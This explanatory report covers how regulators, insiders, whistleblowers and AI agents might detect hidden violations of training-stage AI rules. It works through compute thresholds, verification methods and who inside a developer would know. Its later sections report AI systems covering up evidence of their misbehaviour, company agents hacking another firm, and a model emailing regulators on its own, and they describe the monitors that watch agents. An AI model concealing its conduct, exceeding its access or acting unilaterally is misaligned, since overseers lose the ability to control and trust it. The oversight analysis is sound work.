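# Whistleblowers and Insiders in Detecting Hidden AI Training Violations

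## Hidden training violations and the people who could report them

Some AI laws place duties on a developer while a model is still in training, or at least before anyone outside the company can use it. For example, a developer may have to tell a regulator about a very large training run or carry out safety tests that it has promised. A developer commits a hidden training violation when it breaks one of these training-stage rules and conceals the breach. The people most likely to know of the breach are insiders: current and former employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, and outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. An insider who reports suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it is a whistleblower.

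Most training-stage rules apply only above a certain amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP). Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues explain in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* why lawmakers like this measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, a regulator can in principle verify it afterwards, and the cost of reaching a high threshold keeps universities and small companies out of scope.

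Suppose a developer with offices in California and Paris trains a language model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both the European and the Californian thresholds, and files nothing with anyone. It never sells the model or puts it online, but its engineers use it inside the company to write code and help design the next model. Whether this developer has broken the law is harder to determine than it looks, and the answer is different in Europe and California.

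### The duties in force in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report some models based on training compute alone. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Under the wording in force, shown on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will.

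That second condition can move the deadline to before training ends. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies should estimate the total before the large pre-training run (which gives a model its general abilities) begins, because they allocate their chips in advance. An estimate above the threshold triggers the notice, which must give the figure to two significant digits and describe the method behind it. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking its actual use. Developers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce those risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which on the Commission's reading begins with the same pre-training run. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement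 on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Our hypothetical developer could argue that the duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and that it has placed nothing there. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls the coverage of internally used models an open question, and no court has yet had to decide it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before that point. But a recital to the Act treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Pistillo finds this the more persuasive route to coverage, because a company that wants useful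 work from a model will nearly always build it into a larger system first. He thinks the exemptions support carve-outs for particular uses, but hardly a total exclusion. Under the European Commission's middle position, internal use counts when it is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or when it affects the rights of people in the Union. A model that writes the code for next year's commercial product may well meet that test.

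California has no equivalent of the European notice. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, but it need not tell the state. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, though its framework must describe how it assesses such risk. A further report on each model is due only when the developer deploys it, which means making it available to a third party. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic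 risk, and large developers may not mislead about their compliance with their frameworks. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them.

California law allows the hypothetical developer to train a model without disclosing it. But if the developer is large enough, it breaks the law if it has no framework, doesn't follow the one it has, or withholds the summaries of its internal-use assessments.

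Two other states have passed similar laws that do not yet apply. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, describes it as close to California's SB 53, but with more detailed frameworks and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual independent audit of compliance, which neither California nor New York does, but those audits start in 2028, according to *United States* (Tam), a briefing from the law firm Baker McKenzie. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, groups all three state laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

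Developers notify the European Commission but do not need its consent, and no American law described in these sources requires them to get permission before training. US federal law has become weaker since President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. President Biden had signed the order in 2023, and it introduced the first compute threshold. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) confirms that the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI statute.

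The status of the federal review framework for advanced models is unclear. In July, Hess (2026) described it in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* as a voluntary evaluation before public release, but noted doubts about whether it was really voluntary. By October, Conner (2026) was calling it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and the government had not published the framework's text. If Hess's description is right, a company that never releases its model would not go through this review.

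A true training permit exists only as a proposal. In *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) reported in November on the Ban Superintelligence Act, which would create a federal department to issue permits for work on "advanced" AI and give it complete access to developers' data centres. The worst offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, and employees could be banned from the industry for ten years.

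### Four violations and what a regulator must prove

An **undeclared run** is a training run that the developer should have reported or obtained authorisation for, but did not. The regulator can check its own files for a missing notice, but it must then learn that the run took place, that this developer controlled it, and that it crossed the threshold or was going to. It also needs to know when the developer became aware of this, because the two weeks for giving notice start then. The developer's intention may matter too, because the European Commission expects notice from companies that are training "with a view to" placing a model on the market. A company's plans for an unfinished model are usually recorded only inside the company.

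**Understated compute** means that the developer admits to the run and gives too low a figure for it, or uses a low figure to justify giving no notice at all. The Commission's guidelines offer a formula based on hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips achieve. Suppose 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second run for 30 days at 40% utilisation. The total is about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, just over the European threshold. Using 31% for utilisation instead gives about 8.0 × 10^24, which is under the threshold. An outsider who had somehow counted the chips and timed the run would still not know which utilisation figure was right.

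The rules also leave room for honest disagreement. A developer may use any estimation method that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30%, and in the example the true total is 29% above the false one. A regulator would need the utilisation logs, evidence of what the engineers believed when they chose 31%, and information on what each block of computing was for. Computing spent on generating private synthetic training data counts towards the total, even if the developer later threw the data away. The total excludes exploratory research, safety evaluations and the training of a larger "parent" model from which the developer distils a smaller one. The same chips can do all of these jobs, so a developer can lower its total by relabelling some of the work. California's lawmakers seem to have noticed a version of this problem. From 2027, when the state's Department of Technology recommends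 changes to SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

A **skipped safeguard** is a test or protection that the developer omits even though the law required it or the developer's own framework promised it. As Kodama and Chen point out, SB 53 makes the commitments in a published framework legally binding. For example, a framework might promise to test whether a new model can help with biological weapons before staff use it widely. The promise is public, but the regulator has to find out when wide use began and whether the test had happened by then. A test that nobody ran leaves no results to find, and a record written afterwards can look much like a genuine one. Vague promises are also a problem, because SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" a list of topics, and a loose enough description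 is difficult to breach.

A **falsified filing** is a report to a regulator, or a required public statement, that the developer knows to be false or materially incomplete. Proving it requires showing both what the truth was and that the developer knew it. California's ban on false statements does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a wrong figure or an over-optimistic summary is not enough by itself. The best evidence is likely to be an internal document that contradicts the filing, or a person who heard the filing discussed.

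Secrecy around the filings adds to the difficulty. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, amendments replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries to the state. (The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.) The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. There are good security reasons for this, but it means that rival developers and academic researchers, who might notice an implausible claim, will never read the summaries. Most of the people who can compare a summary with the underlying assessment work for the company that wrote both.

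### What release changes

Once a developer releases a model, anyone with an account can test it. Researchers can check whether it helps with dangerous tasks, compare its behaviour with the published safety report, and repeat one another's experiments. The AI Act also gives companies that build products on a model the right to lodge a complaint against its developer, but an unreleased model has no such customers.

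A training run offers nothing comparable. It leaves job logs, chip allocations, invoices, messages and people's memories, nearly all of them in the hands of the developer or its suppliers. If the model is later released, outsiders can measure what it does, but they cannot tell from its answers how much discarded synthetic data went into it or whether a test took place in March or in May.

Outsiders can eventually test most commercial models, though never the one in the hypothetical case. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and he cites a May 2026 METR report that put the best internal models about two months ahead of the best public ones.

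### How a violation can come to light

A regulator can learn of a violation through inspection, using its own powers to demand information and examine models. It can also rely on technical monitoring from outside, such as measuring the power a data centre draws, or on an audit by an independent assessor. The developer can report itself, which the European notification duty relies on. Or somebody can send a tip, which is a single report of suspected wrongdoing, whether or not it proves true. Article 52 of the AI Act leaves all these routes open, because it says the Commission may itself designate a systemic-risk model that nobody has notified if it "becomes aware" of the model, without specifying how.

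Governments can encourage tips in several ways. They can pay the whistleblower an award, or bounty, which is usually a share of the penalty the government collects. They can allow qui tam suits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the money recovered. They can also pass anti-retaliation laws, which forbid employers to fire or otherwise punish someone for a protected report and provide remedies if they do. Both SB 53 and EU law contain some form of this protection.

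How much enforcement depends on insiders is partly a matter of probability. Detection probability is the chance that a violation comes to the enforcer's notice by any route. Let T be the chance that an insider's tip exposes a given violation, and O the chance that inspection, monitoring, audit or self-report does. If the two are independent, the detection probability is

1 − (1 − T)(1 − O)

Without insiders, T is zero and the expression reduces to O. The question is then which of the four violations have an O close to zero. In practice, the two chances are not independent. A developer that expects an engineer to talk may report itself first, and inspectors sometimes learn from a tip which building to visit, so removing insiders would lower O too. Noticing a violation is also easier than proving it. In the hypothetical case, a regulator might suspect the run from the electricity bill alone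 and still need someone from the Paris office to explain what the machines were doing.

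## What outsiders can detect without an informant

A regulator with no source inside a developer must either check the developer's declaration of how much compute it used or, if there is no declaration, find out whether there was anything to declare. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats these tasks separately because they call for different evidence.

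### Checking a declared figure

A declaration gives the regulator something to test. Erben and colleagues suggest asking for two estimates and comparing them. One uses the hardware formula given earlier. The other uses the size of the model and its training data. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word):

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The Commission could also estimate this figure from energy use, because the AI Act requires developers to record a model's known or estimated energy consumption. This check needs no new technology, and the Commission already has the power to request the documents.

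The check is coarse, though. Two estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues give a gap of more than tenfold as their example of an implausible one. The false total in the earlier example was too low by a factor of only 1.3, which was enough to bring the run under the legal threshold but too small for the comparison to detect. The developer also supplies all the inputs, and Erben and colleagues accept that the method can expose inconsistent figures but not a fraudulent report whose figures agree.

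### Why undeclared runs are harder to rule out

When a training run is undeclared, a regulator has no stated date, location or chip count to check. To be confident that no such run took place, the regulator would have to find all the hardware that could have hosted one and account for how that hardware was used.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split this into two problems: unreported work in data centres the regulator knows about, and data centres it doesn't know about. They add these to the two problems with declared work, which are whether the declaration is accurate and whether the declared work follows the rules. A developer that wants to hide something will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the lowest of the four:

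detection ≈ min(d1, d2, d3, d4)

If three of the checks each catch 90% of violations and the check for hidden data centres catches 20%, a developer that can freely choose how to cheat faces a 20% risk of detection. In practice, the expense of a secret data centre limits that choice. Baker and colleagues also note that this calculation ignores small violations spread across several routes. Still, it shows why improving the checks on declared compute may do little to deter undeclared runs.

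Their study is mainly about agreements between rival states, where a government may help conceal a violation. A domestic regulator with legal powers over the developer should find violations easier to detect.

### Chip sales and locations

According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of advanced AI chips. A regulator that knew who had bought these chips would have a list of the companies able to train a large model.

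Chipmakers and their customers would have to cooperate. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring vendors to disclose large sales and combining these records with public statements, such as Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Baker and colleagues propose going further by checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips from the time they leave the factory until they are destroyed. Chips already in circulation would be a problem, since Nvidia alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024.

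As of 2025, these were still proposals. The United States restricted exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, but export rules don't govern what owners do with the chips. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second.

That cut-off was high compared with the European training threshold of 10^25 operations. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example can pass that threshold in a month, but a map of clusters drawn to the American standard would have left it out, because its peak speed of 10^19 operations per second is a tenth of the American reporting level. A cluster exactly at the cut-off could finish the hypothetical developer's run of 2 × 10^26 operations in about 58 days at 40% utilisation. Knowing that a company owned such a cluster would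 make the company a suspect, but it could equally have used the cluster to serve customers for those 58 days.

### Data-centre construction and power draw

Large data centres are hard to build unnoticed. Satellite and infrared images can help locate them, and suppliers' records and news reports can help identify them, all without the developer's cooperation. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that such methods can show broadly what a country is doing, including its investment in computing and power. Erben and colleagues would use this kind of monitoring only as a last resort, for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud, because it is intrusive.

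The pattern of electricity use may say more than a photograph of the building. Training repeats the same sequence of steps many times, which can give its power draw a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a data centre behind a single meter, where one large training run is mixed with smaller jobs:

total power = main run + smaller training runs + fine-tuning runs

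A verifier would have to tell from the combined reading whether the data centre is doing the main training run or inference, which is the running of a finished model. The small training runs, present in either case, make this harder because their rhythms fall in the same range as the main run's.

The method is still at the research stage. To use it, a regulator would need readings from whoever operates the meter, possibly a utility company. Even a correct result would show only that a large training run was probably under way behind that meter. The regulator would still need to find out how many operations the run used and which company ordered it.

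### Cloud providers' customer records

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which keep records of who each customer is, what hardware it reserved and for how long. Providers also collect data on network traffic and energy use to maintain their equipment. If a customer had tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network for long enough, Erben and colleagues would treat that as evidence of a large training run.

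Regulators could require cloud providers to identify their largest customers, as banks must do under anti-money-laundering rules. Executive Order 14110 called for a basic version covering foreign customers who trained highly capable models. Without such a duty, providers have the records but regulators don't routinely receive them. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the European Commission would also depend on foreign governments or on companies' goodwill. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud provider for records to prove they have complied.

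The provider's records give an upper limit on the size of a training run, because a customer may leave chips idle or use them for other work. The records are also less reassuring when the developer and the provider are closely linked or belong to the same company. If our hypothetical developer owns its data centre, there is no independent provider to ask.

A developer might also split a training run among several accounts or providers so that no single part reaches the reporting threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to breaking up a bank transfer to avoid a reporting limit, and proposes a two-stage method for detecting split runs.

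In the first stage, the provider checks each job's total operations, speed and bandwidth between machines, each against a limit. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as "potentially training". If the legal threshold is 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist would set the limit for a single job at around 10^24, so that a job containing one-hundredth of a threshold-sized training run is still flagged.

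In the second stage, the system adds up a customer's suspicious jobs, combining those that ran one after another and simultaneous ones that exchanged a lot of data. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed would be enough to train a frontier model within three or four years, the regulator inspects the customer. Seferis and Fist accept that this would cause false alarms because they consider an unnecessary inspection better than a missed run. The number of inspections should be manageable because few companies can afford frontier training.

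Their conclusion that detection is "likely feasible" rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- Those providers can record the necessary data without looking at customers' code.
- They can verify who their customers are.
- They can share reports with one another or with a regulator.
- Developers want to finish a model within about 18 months.

The fourth assumption was only partly true when Seferis and Fist wrote the paper, and making it fully true would require agreement between countries. The paper contains no test on real cloud data, and they say the public datasets do not represent frontier training. Their result is a reasoned argument that the method should work if the assumptions hold.

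They acknowledge that it would fail if separate parts of a run could train with almost no communication between them. They think this is unlikely at frontier scale, because the experiments they cite used much smaller models. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the more pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency. Monitoring would then have to include small data centres too.

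### Network traffic

Cloud providers already measure how much data moves between machines and into or out of their data centres. Heavy, regular traffic suggests that many chips are working on the same job, but a count of bytes does not identify the model or the training data.

To learn more, a verifier would have to sample the data itself. Baker and colleagues describe "network taps", devices that record part of what chips send one another so that a verifier can compare it with the declared work. The data centre's owner would have to allow the taps and, if the traffic is encrypted, share the key. The strongest version would also require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes FlexHEG, the best-known family of such designs, as still at an early stage.

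### Measurements on the chips

Measurements taken at the chip can distinguish different kinds of work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a current probe to a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier used only the power draw to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. One sign of training was the step in which the system updates the model's parameters. The probe sampled at 10 MHz, but most of the useful signal was below about 20 kHz, so slower instruments might be enough.

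*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already provide, so it requires no added probe and does not slow the chip down. It offers a way to classify the work on each machine, a step that Seferis and Fist's method depends on. Both techniques require access to the data centre or trustworthy readings from its operator, and both are research results that regulators do not yet use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined operator could get around most technical checks until the research advances considerably.

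Even if a sensor correctly distinguished training from inference, a regulator that added up only the training could undercount. Generating synthetic data is inference, but it can count towards the training total under European rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as the two become more alike.

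### The four violations compared

The table compares what each signal could contribute in each case, assuming that the regulator can obtain it.

| Signal | Undeclared run | Understated compute | Skipped safeguard | Falsified filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and locations | Identifies companies able to carry out a large run | Gives an upper limit if the running time is known | No evidence | Could contradict a false chip count |
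| Construction and power draw | Locates large sites and may suggest training | Supports a rough estimate | No evidence | Could contradict false energy figures |
| Cloud customer records | Links a customer to chips and dates | Gives an upper limit on the total | Little evidence | Could contradict false dates or hardware details |
| Network traffic | Suggests that many chips shared one job | Could help check the declared work if taps were available | Little evidence without the content of the data | Could expose a mismatch with the declared work if taps were available |
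| Chip measurements | Distinguishes training from other work | Helps estimate utilisation | Little evidence, because a safety test resembles other inference | No evidence about test results |

The signals are most useful against undeclared runs and large understatements of compute. They are much weaker against skipped safeguards and falsified test results.

The evidence suggests that physical signals can reveal computing but only limited information about its purpose. Chip measurements can distinguish training from inference, but the law often depends on finer distinctions, such as whether a training job was exploratory research or part of the final model. Baker and colleagues judge classification from chip measurements too coarse to complete any of their four checks by itself. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly says that power meters and bandwidth monitors cannot show what computation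 is taking place inside the chips.

Skipped safeguards are especially hard for outsiders to detect. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activity involving thousands of chips over several months, and a safety test will often be much smaller. Skipping one could easily change a power reading by less than the margin of error. Some safeguards, such as a manager's decision to delay internal use until a review is complete, may involve hardly any computing.

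Altered results are no easier to detect from outside. If a developer runs a test and then changes the score in its report, its chips have done the same work as if it had reported the true score.

### Re-running the work

Verifiers could check part of a developer's account of a training run by repeating some of the computation. The developer would save copies of its model at intervals, along with the code and data it used between them. The verifier would choose random sections of the training, run them again on trusted chips and check that the results roughly matched. Power sensors would show whether the declared work accounted for all the computing in the data centre. Together these checks could expose a false account, including one that left out a large part of the run.

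The verifier could also run its own safety tests on the finished model. If the developer had reported that the model failed at a dangerous task but the verifier found that it succeeded, the regulator would have strong grounds to investigate. Retesting would reveal some altered results, though results could also differ because the two sides ran the test differently. It would not prove that the developer had run the original test before staff began using the model.

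To detect a missing test, the regulator would need a record made at the time. Baker and colleagues describe chips that sign a digital certificate for each job, confirming which code ran on which model and what it produced. If the chips could not skip or delete certificates, the regulator could detect a missing test from the lack of a certificate. Developers could still protect their trade secrets, because "confidential computing" features let a verifier run an agreed program on private data and see only the result.

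Parts of this technology exist. Nvidia and other companies sell chips with confidential computing, which the UK AI Security Institute used in a pilot of private safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined. A limited form of the certificate system is also available as open-source software. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to rely on. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies. If the flaws are in the hardware, owners may have to replace the chips, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

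Estimates of when such a system could be ready differ widely. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design and deploy devices outside the chips within months, while new features inside the chips would take several years. Estimates from the experts consulted for the UN brief ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. All these estimates concern verification between states. A national regulator might move faster if it could order a developer to install equipment.

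Baker and colleagues regard methods that rely on personnel, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews, as the quickest to set up. A complete set of signed certificates could show that a filing was wrong and that a test never ran, but people would still be needed to answer other questions, such as whether the executive who signed the filing knew.

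## Who inside a developer would know

Few people in a large AI company know both what happened during a training run and what the company told a regulator about it. Engineers who monitor the chips may never see the filing, and the lawyers who write it may have no direct knowledge of the run.

### A training run by role

The hypothetical developer's run of 2 × 10^26 operations would need about 64,000 chips to finish in 90 days, at the chip speed and 40% utilisation of the earlier example. Companies rarely publish which employees can see what, so the following is inferred from what each job involves.

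Finance staff approve the chip purchases or the cloud contract months before a training run. They know the cost and the dates, and experienced staff could guess that such a large bill was for a frontier model. They also know whether revenue has passed the $500 million that triggers California's heavier duties. They probably don't know how many operations the run used or what the company has filed.

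The data team collects text and generates synthetic data. It knows how many tokens the model was trained on, one of the two figures needed for the six-operations rule. It also knows how much synthetic data the company generated and threw away, which can count towards the European total. Outsiders learn little about this work. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, gives OpenAI a score of zero for disclosing how it acquired its training data.

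Pre-training engineers choose the model's size and run the main training job. They come closest to knowing the full compute figure because they need an estimate to plan the run. Cluster operations staff know the number of chips, the running time and the utilisation, but they may not be able to tell from a job's label whether it was exploratory research or part of the final model. The post-training team refines the model with further examples and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. This team knows how much compute it added, but not necessarily how much had already been used.

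Safety testers know which tests they ran, when, and what the results were. Security staff control access to the model and can tell from their logs when employees began using it widely.

Lawyers and policy staff know what the company filed and when, but they depend on technical colleagues for the numbers. A false utilisation figure from an engineer can mislead them as easily as it can mislead the regulator. Outside the company, cloud account managers and data-centre technicians can see the customer, the chips and the power use, but they have no reason to know the model's size or read the customer's filings.

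A few people connect these groups: the technical lead who supplies the compute figure, the compliance manager who asks for it, and the executive who signs.

### How many people could recognise each violation

Contributor lists give a rough idea of how many people work on a model. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 people, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its V3 model lists about 200. These lists include people who made small contributions, and they don't show who knew the total compute. But they suggest that at a large developer, hundreds of people would know that a frontier run had taken place.

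The numbers in this table are guesses for a developer with several hundred people working on the model.

| Violation | People who see some of the evidence | People who could recognise the violation from what they already know |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared run | Hundreds | 5–20, who know the run's size and that the company sent no notice |
| Understated compute | 20–50 | 3–10, who know both the real total and the declared one |
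| Skipped safeguard | 20–100 | 10–30, who know the testing schedule and when wide use began |
| Falsified filing | 10–50 | 2–10, who know the filing's contents and the facts behind it |

Skipped safeguards are the exception to the split between engineers and lawyers, because a tester doesn't need to see any filing to compare the company's published safety framework with what the team did. But the summaries that go to the state are confidential, so a tester might never find out if someone altered their results in one.

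For the other violations, the regulator can fill in some of what an insider doesn't know. An engineer who reports a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations doesn't need to know whether the company declared it, because the European Commission can check its own files. A lawyer who has seen only the filing can help much less, since the regulator already has it.

The split therefore prevents suspicion more than it prevents proof. An engineer who assumes that the legal department sent the notice has no reason to contact anyone. The AI Act helps a little by requiring the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. An engineer who couldn't find the company's model on the list would at least have a reason to ask a colleague.

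### Secrecy between teams

Developers have commercial reasons to keep their teams' knowledge separate. OpenAI treats the internal designs of its models as one of its most closely guarded secrets, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times.

Information still spreads within a company, and far more people may know something than are supposed to. In summer 2026, the safety researcher Mikita Balesni posted an outside proposal against harder-to-monitor model designs in an OpenAI chat channel. About two dozen staff could read it, including the chief scientist. Jasmine Wang, another safety researcher, said she still had access to an executive's email nearly a year after asking the company to remove that access.

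Fear can stop people from sharing what they know. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, citing their handling of sensitive information, a reason they dispute. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said afterward that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. OpenAI denies that it fired the three for speaking out. If employees also become reluctant to question one another, an engineer's doubts about a run are less likely to reach someone who has seen the filing.

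### Automation and the number of witnesses

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, now do much of the work once done by people who could have witnessed a violation. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

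AI's role in Anthropic's work has grown quickly. In an earlier company survey, most employees said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude. Mint reports that in the September 2026 figures, AI collaborated with people or led the work in more than 90% of the company's AI research and development.

These figures come from the company, which used its own models to rate the work for the 26% figure. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the field has no standard method for such measurements. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the wider evidence as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary" company releases. The figures also measure work, not how many people know about a training run, and that number could stay the same even if a developer automated a quarter of its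 research.

Someone who supervises an AI agent sees less than someone who does the task by hand. Suppose a manager wants to move some of a run's compute into the "exploratory research" category. An engineer who had to relabel the jobs one by one would probably wonder why. If an agent relabels them as part of a larger tidying-up task, the engineer supervising it may see only a message that the accounts are in order. Claude does not yet work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so people are still checking much of the work.

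The effect would be larger if a company of 100 people did the work of 10,000 or more, a future Anthropic considers plausible. If 3% of employees could recognise a violation, a company of 10,000 would have 300 potential witnesses and a company of 100 would have three. People in a small company may each know more, which would make the drop smaller. But if every witness has some chance of reporting, a violation known to three people is more likely to stay secret than one known to 300.

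Agents also leave written records, which an investigator could read long after a human witness had forgotten the details. At Anthropic, every agent action passes through an automated monitor before it takes effect. But the developer holds these records, and someone has to know they are worth requesting. They may also be incomplete. METR's *Updates* page lists an October 2026 post warning that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and urging companies to protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

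### AI systems as reporters

An AI agent that found evidence of a violation could in principle report it. In a test described in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model found what looked like faked clinical-trial data and emailed US regulators about it. The testers had given it email access and told it to act boldly on its values. Anthropic warned that such behaviour could misfire if a user gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

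Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, tested several families of models on staged cases of misconduct and found that reporting rates varied widely between families. Models reported more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when the assigned task was more complex or they had more alternatives to reporting. A regulator could hardly rely on models to report violations when their reporting depends on how the developer words their instructions.

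False alarms are a serious problem even for an accurate system, because violations are rare. Suppose an AI reviewer reads a million work records, ten of which contain evidence of a violation. If it catches all ten but wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless records, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 1% of its reports are correct.

Anthropic's monitor for its own agents analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a human. These figures don't show how many of the blocked actions were harmless or how many harmful ones got through. The monitoring also looks for misconduct by the agents, not for hidden training violations by the developer.

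The harder objection to answer is that a developer controls its own AI agents. It chooses what they can read, whether they can send email and what behaviour their training rewards. A developer that intended to hide a run could stop its agents from contacting a regulator more easily than it could stop its engineers. An AI reporter would be more useful in a company whose leaders wanted to know about violations by their own staff.

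### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access, know what to look for, and their careers don't depend on promotion within the company. In 2026 they became a small second group of insiders, on terms that differed considerably between companies.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, is the broadest of these arrangements. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices. METR may question the redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

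METR's staff cannot see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The last two exclusions matter for training violations. The architecture may include the model's size, which METR would need to check the total compute with the six-operations rule. Legal privilege can cover a company's discussions with its lawyers about whether it has to notify a regulator. METR's staff might therefore see a run but not the advice about declaring it, which would leave them in much the same position as the engineers.

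OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, was narrower. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for three weeks in July and August to test the company's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

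Earlier work at OpenAI shows how much these terms vary. METR (2026) evaluated the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) could state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public.

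In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors can use some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and saved versions of models. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, so it will know a good deal about at least that run.

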